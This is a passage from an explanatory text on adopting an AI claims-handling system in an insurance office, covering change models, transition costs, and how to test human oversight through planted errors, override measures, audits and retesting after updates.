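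### What change models add

Managers often turn to a general model of change. John Kotter's model, published in the 1990s, has eight steps, from creating a sense of urgency and building a coalition to achieving early successes and making the change part of the culture. ADKAR, which Jeff Hiatt developed at the consultancy Prosci, describes what each person needs in order to change: awareness, desire, knowledge, ability and reinforcement.

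There is little evidence that either model works as a whole. Kotter based his model mainly on his own experience of companies. In a 2012 review, Steven Appelbaum and colleagues found support for most of his steps separately, but no formal study of all eight together. Much of the evidence for ADKAR comes from Prosci's own surveys of people who manage change, who may not judge its success impartially.

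ADKAR is still a convenient checklist. For example, a handler who understands the new screen but doesn't have three minutes for each claim has knowledge without ability, and more training won't help. Both models are less suitable for deciding whether a change should go ahead. Kotter's emphasis on urgency can push managers to proceed when the system has just failed a gate. Managers who follow either model may also treat objections as resistance to overcome, but a handler who keeps rejecting the system's proposals may have found a fault. HSE warns that serious problems can be hidden among ordinary complaints.

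### What the transition costs

A new system can reduce productivity before it improves it. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues studied AI in US manufacturing, using official data on tens of thousands of firms from 2017 and 2021. Productivity initially fell by about 1.3 percentage points at firms that adopted AI. When the researchers corrected for differences between firms that chose to adopt it and those that didn't, the estimated fall was as large as 60 points. The estimate depends heavily on this correction, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Firms that had adopted AI early did better in the longer run. The data predate current language models and come from factories, where new technology may require new machines.

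Reversing a change also takes effort. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, and admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant, but even this partial reversal required it to find new people.

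At the claims office, silent running adds work before the system saves any. The system gets 40 proposals a day wrong and the handlers get 30 decisions wrong. If they never made the same mistake, they would disagree on about 70 claims a day. Settling these at 12 minutes each would take 14 hours a day, or 420 hours over six weeks. A day's training for all 25 handlers would add 200 hours. The handlers already work full days on claims, so the office would have to pay for overtime or temporary staff.

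The office expects wider release to reduce the daily work from 200 hours to 48, which would recover these 620 hours in little more than four days. It loses far more by waiting, because it forgoes 760 hours of possible savings each week before wider release. This explains why managers want to skip stages.

Delay can also harm customers. If the plan works as expected, it will leave about 16 mistakes a day instead of 30, so six weeks of silent running means roughly 400 mistakes that the new arrangement might have avoided. This is a good reason to end each stage as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but a weaker reason to skip one, because the figure of 16 depends on the assumptions that the stages test. The office can save time by preparing the pilot during silent running and by releasing the kinds of claim that pass first while it collects more evidence on the others.

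The office should let handlers go more slowly than it makes any other change. When wider release begins, it could move 14 of them to complaints and other work, but keep them employed and practised in their old work until the review six months later. Paying their wages for those months would allow the office to reverse its decision.

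## Testing whether the oversight works

Six months after wider release, the claims office must decide whether to keep its new arrangement. It needs evidence that its handlers catch the system's mistakes, but the easiest figures to collect don't provide it.

### Why the usual figures mislead

The override rate is the share of proposals that reviewers change. A low rate can mean that the system's proposals are good or that reviewers aren't reading them. Even a rate that looks about right is weak evidence that the oversight works. In a hypothetical example, two groups of handlers each review 1,000 proposals, and 40 in each set are wrong.

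| | Careful group | Careless group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals corrected | 24 (60%) | 4 (10%) |
| Right proposals spoiled | 9.6 (1%) | 28.8 (3%) |
| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Mistakes left | 25.6 | 64.8 |

A manager who saw only the override rates would think the groups equally good.

Signed approvals are no better, because someone can sign without reading or understanding the claim. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe how an auditor might turn the EU's AI Act into a checklist covering whether overseers know about automation bias, whether they have had training and whether there is a stop button. The claims office could tick all three boxes while its handlers approved claims unread. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can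 always argue afterwards that its design was the best possible.

### Five better measures

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Errors that the office plants on purpose | Handlers who don't notice wrong proposals |
| False override rate | A senior handler decides changed claims again | Handlers who spoil right proposals |
| Review time by difficulty | Screen logs, sorted by type of claim | Handlers who skim the hard claims |
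| Time to intervene | The interval between a fault's first wrong output and the order that stops it | Reports that nobody acts on |
| Harm that got through | Audits, complaints and reopened claims | Failures anywhere in the arrangement |

The office needs the first two together. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person must tell real signs of trouble from harmless ones. The theory separates skill from readiness to raise the alarm. It measures skill as

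*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The careful group scores 2.6 and the careless group 0.6. If the careful handlers became more suspicious without becoming more skilful, they might catch 73% of wrong proposals but spoil 2.5% of right ones. That would leave about 35 mistakes a day, more than the 30 they made without AI, although their catch rate had improved.

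Review times are useful only when compared with each other. Handlers who spend 90 seconds each on a cracked windscreen and a collapsed ceiling are probably not reading the ceiling claim properly. A rule that every review must last three minutes wouldn't help, because a handler can leave the screen open and do something else.

Time to intervene matters because a fault repeats until someone stops it. In the earlier example, the system confused new leaks with old ones for a group of customers who together make 60 claims a day. If the audit lead took six working hours to suspend the system, it would make proposals on another 45 of their claims.

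The harm that oversight failed to prevent is the measure closest to its purpose, but such harm is slow to appear and complaints undercount it. The office should record the number of mistakes and how serious each one was, including how long a wrongly refused family waited for repairs. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, also reports a working group's proposal to compare the system's performance with and without oversight, and to measure how much money and mental effort the oversight takes.

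### Planted errors in airport security

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Schwaninger and Wales say in *One year later* that the idea predates its use in airport security, citing Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Many airports now use it in a system called threat image projection.

The software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other forbidden item to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it added an image to that scan. If it did, the officer examines the scan again without the false image. If it didn't, staff investigate the bag further. The added images measure officers' performance, give them feedback they would otherwise seldom get, and show them threats more often,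 which helps because people tend to miss rare things.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good officers from poor ones. They measured this using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect individuals, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

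Officers' scores rose during the study, and once most were near the maximum, the images distinguished less well between them. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. The data can't show whether the officers became more skilful or came to recognise the images.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items in their baggage. Officers who did better on planted images were more likely to pass these tests. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. A person's score on planted errors may therefore overstate how many real errors they catch.

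Unrealistic test images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 planted images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the item looked badly placed or because no attacker would have put it there. In one case, the software had laid a gun on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% for images added to loose items in trays but only 8% for those inside bags.

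Unrealistic images can also teach officers to look for signs of a fake instead of a weapon. Officers have an incentive to do this because EU rules require those who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping the covert tests as well, because officers who only ever see planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it planted nothing.

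### Planting errors in the claims queue

The claims office has a good source of realistic errors in the wrong proposals the system made during silent running. It can copy some of the affected claims, change the names and put them in the queue. These errors will be somewhat too easy to catch, because the collection leaves out mistakes that the handler and the system both made. The office should replace the copies regularly, before handlers begin to recognise them.

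A planted error must never reach a customer. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, but only in test environments, because using it in live work could cause a real error. Airports avoid this by having the officer look at the bag again. The claims office could plant errors more safely in copies of closed claims than in open ones, with these precautions:

- Each copy carries a mark that handlers can't see and that makes the payment and letter systems reject it.
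- Before each day's payments go out, the audit lead checks that the systems have rejected as many copies as the office planted.
- Each copy has an internal phone number, so that nobody rings a real customer about a claim settled last year.
- The office leaves the copies out of its error figures and out of any data that the supplier uses to retrain the system.

If the office can't guarantee all this, it should run the test in a training room. The result will then probably be too favourable, because the handlers will expect errors.

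Keeping the whole exercise secret would damage trust once someone found out. The office can tell handlers that it plants errors without saying which claims contain them, and can promise to use the results only to judge the review as a whole. Each handler would see too few planted errors for a reliable individual score anyway. With 200 errors divided among 25 handlers, each gets eight. A handler who catches 60% in the long run has a 17% chance of catching three or fewer of those eight, so about four of 25 equally good handlers would look poor by bad luck. At eight errors every 20 working days, it would take a year to give each handler the 100 that airport officers needed for even a first indication. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommended pooling data and using a large, representative collection of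 threats.

The missed errors are worth studying one by one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three conditions for successful monitoring: the information is available, the person notices it, and the person interprets it correctly. A handler who accepted a wrong refusal may have had no photograph of the ceiling, which calls for a better screen. The handler may have had the photograph but not looked at it, which calls for more time, or may have mistaken fresh water marks for old ones, which calls for better training.

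### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the office uses the three-minute review for all 1,000 claims and plants three errors a day for 20 days. Handlers correct 36 of the 60, a catch rate of 60%. That is above the 49% needed to match the old process, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 71%. The office could therefore still be doing slightly worse than it would with no AI.

With ten planted errors a day instead of three, the office would have 200 after the same 20 days. If handlers corrected 120, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%, all of it above the break-even figure. Reviewing 200 copies for three minutes each would take only ten hours in total. A correction should count only if the handler reaches the right decision, not if they replace one wrong decision with another.

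The 49% figure assumes that handlers wrongly override 1% of correct proposals. If they override more than about 1.17%, the break-even rate rises above 53% and the test is inconclusive, so the office has to measure false overrides too. Handlers would change about 670 proposals in 20 days, and a senior handler could decide all of them again in 134 hours. If 192 of the original proposals turned out to be correct, the false override rate would be 1.0%, with an interval from 0.87% to 1.15%. The review would narrowly pass, because the top of that interval is just below 1.17%.

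Comparing two designs takes more data. The office would need about 350 planted errors on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one had raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%. At ten planted errors a day in total, that would take 70 working days.

### Auditing claims that nobody reviewed

Planted errors test the reviewers, so they do not measure how accurately the system handles the 800 claims a day it settles alone under selective review. The office relies on its random audit of 40 claims a day to check those.

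In 20 working days, the office audits 800 claims. If the system's error rate on them is the expected 1%, the audits should find about eight errors. The office needs to decide in advance how many errors should trigger an alarm. The table gives the chance that each rule would trigger one in a 20-day period.

| Rule | If the error rate is still 1% | If it has doubled to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 audits a day, alarm at 12 errors | 11% | 88% |
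| 40 audits a day, alarm at 14 errors | 3% | 73% |
| 80 audits a day, alarm at 25 errors | 2% | 91% |

An alarm at 14 is a reasonable choice. It would go off by chance only about once in two and a half years, and it would detect a doubled error rate within two periods about 93% of the time. Until the alarm goes off, a doubled rate would add eight mistakes a day, or 160 in each period. Auditing 80 claims a day would shorten the likely delay but take eight more hours of handlers' time daily.

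The auditors make mistakes too. Handlers working unaided get 3% of decisions wrong, so the auditors would make about 24 mistakes in 800 audits, three times as many as the system. If the office counted every disagreement as the system's error, the alarm would go off almost every time. So a senior handler has to settle the disagreements, which would take six or seven hours per period.

An overall count can also hide a fault that affects few customers. Suppose the system settles 20 fire claims a day and starts getting 20% of them wrong. The overall error rate would rise only to about 1.5%, and the alarm at 14 would have a 30% chance of detecting the fault. But the audits would include about 20 fire claims, and four of those would be wrong, when the office would normally expect no errors. The audit lead should look at each type of claim separately, and audit more of the types where a mistake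 would do most harm.

### When to analyse the work again

Good results apply only to the arrangement the office tested. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether every system update or change of staff should prompt one. AESIA asks organisations to pay particular attention when a new version of the model or its data arrives. Four kinds of event should prompt the claims office to review its task analysis.

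| Event | What may have changed | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The kinds of mistake, even if their number stays the same | The failure analysis, and the collection of planted errors |
| Inputs change, such as a new claim form or photo app | The cues that handlers and the system rely on | Every step that uses those inputs |
| The office cuts staff or replaces experienced handlers | The time for each claim, and who would notice a failure | The workload calculation, the roles and the means of recovery |
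| The system gains a power, such as changing bank details | The worst result it can cause, and the last point at which someone can stop it | The whole sequence of steps, and the choice of oversight |

A full analysis after every small update would be excessive. The office can keep the 3,000 claims it checked during silent running and put them through each new version. If the new version makes the same mistakes on the same claims, the old analysis probably still holds. The office needs to know when an update happens, so the contract should require the supplier to announce each one.

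Handlers may gradually stop opening the original forms even if the model, the staff and the rules stay the same. The office should therefore also repeat the planted-error test at fixed intervals, such as every six months.

### Should proof come first?

So far, the office has tested its oversight while using it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green argues that authorities should test oversight before relying on it. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes. He found little evidence that people can do so reliably. Sterz and colleagues note in their summary of the criticism that remedies such as training had inconsistent effects. A rule requiring oversight can then make matters worse by letting an authority justify a flawed system by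 pointing to the person who approves its output.

Green concludes that before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification and evidence. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually can't avoid by going elsewhere, but it also makes sense to require justification and evidence from an insurer that decides whether a family's home gets repaired.

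The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people did detect automated systems' errors, and designs that improved joint accuracy. In one such design, the machine offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the machine decides; otherwise a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the list made the combined decisions more accurate. This weakens the claim that oversight generally fails, but an institution still needs to test whether its own oversight works.

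A more serious objection is the expertise and time that testing takes. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that proper tests need expertise in psychology and research methods, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. They suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For the invented office, reviewing the planted errors and rechecking the overrides would take 144 hours, less than one day's work on claims before AI. An office with 20 claims a day that planted one error per 100 claims would need four years to reach 200 planted errors. It would have to test its handlers in a training room or pool results with other offices that use the same system and screen.

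Delay can harm customers too. That is a good reason to start with decisions the office can easily reverse and to test during the pilot, but a weak reason to refuse large claims based on an untested review.

The last reply is that people also make mistakes without AI, and few institutions ever had to prove that their unaided staff decide well. Demanding near-perfect oversight could keep a worse process in place. The office should therefore compare the new error rate with the old one, as in the break-even calculation, and it must have measured the old rate honestly. The average can still improve while some people fare worse. If the new arrangement made fewer mistakes overall but more in poorer districts, people there would have good reason to object.

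These replies justify accepting imperfect proof that reviewers catch errors, and less proof for minor decisions, but they don't justify assuming that reviewers do so without testing them. Until the office has tested its handlers, it should plan as if they catch no errors.
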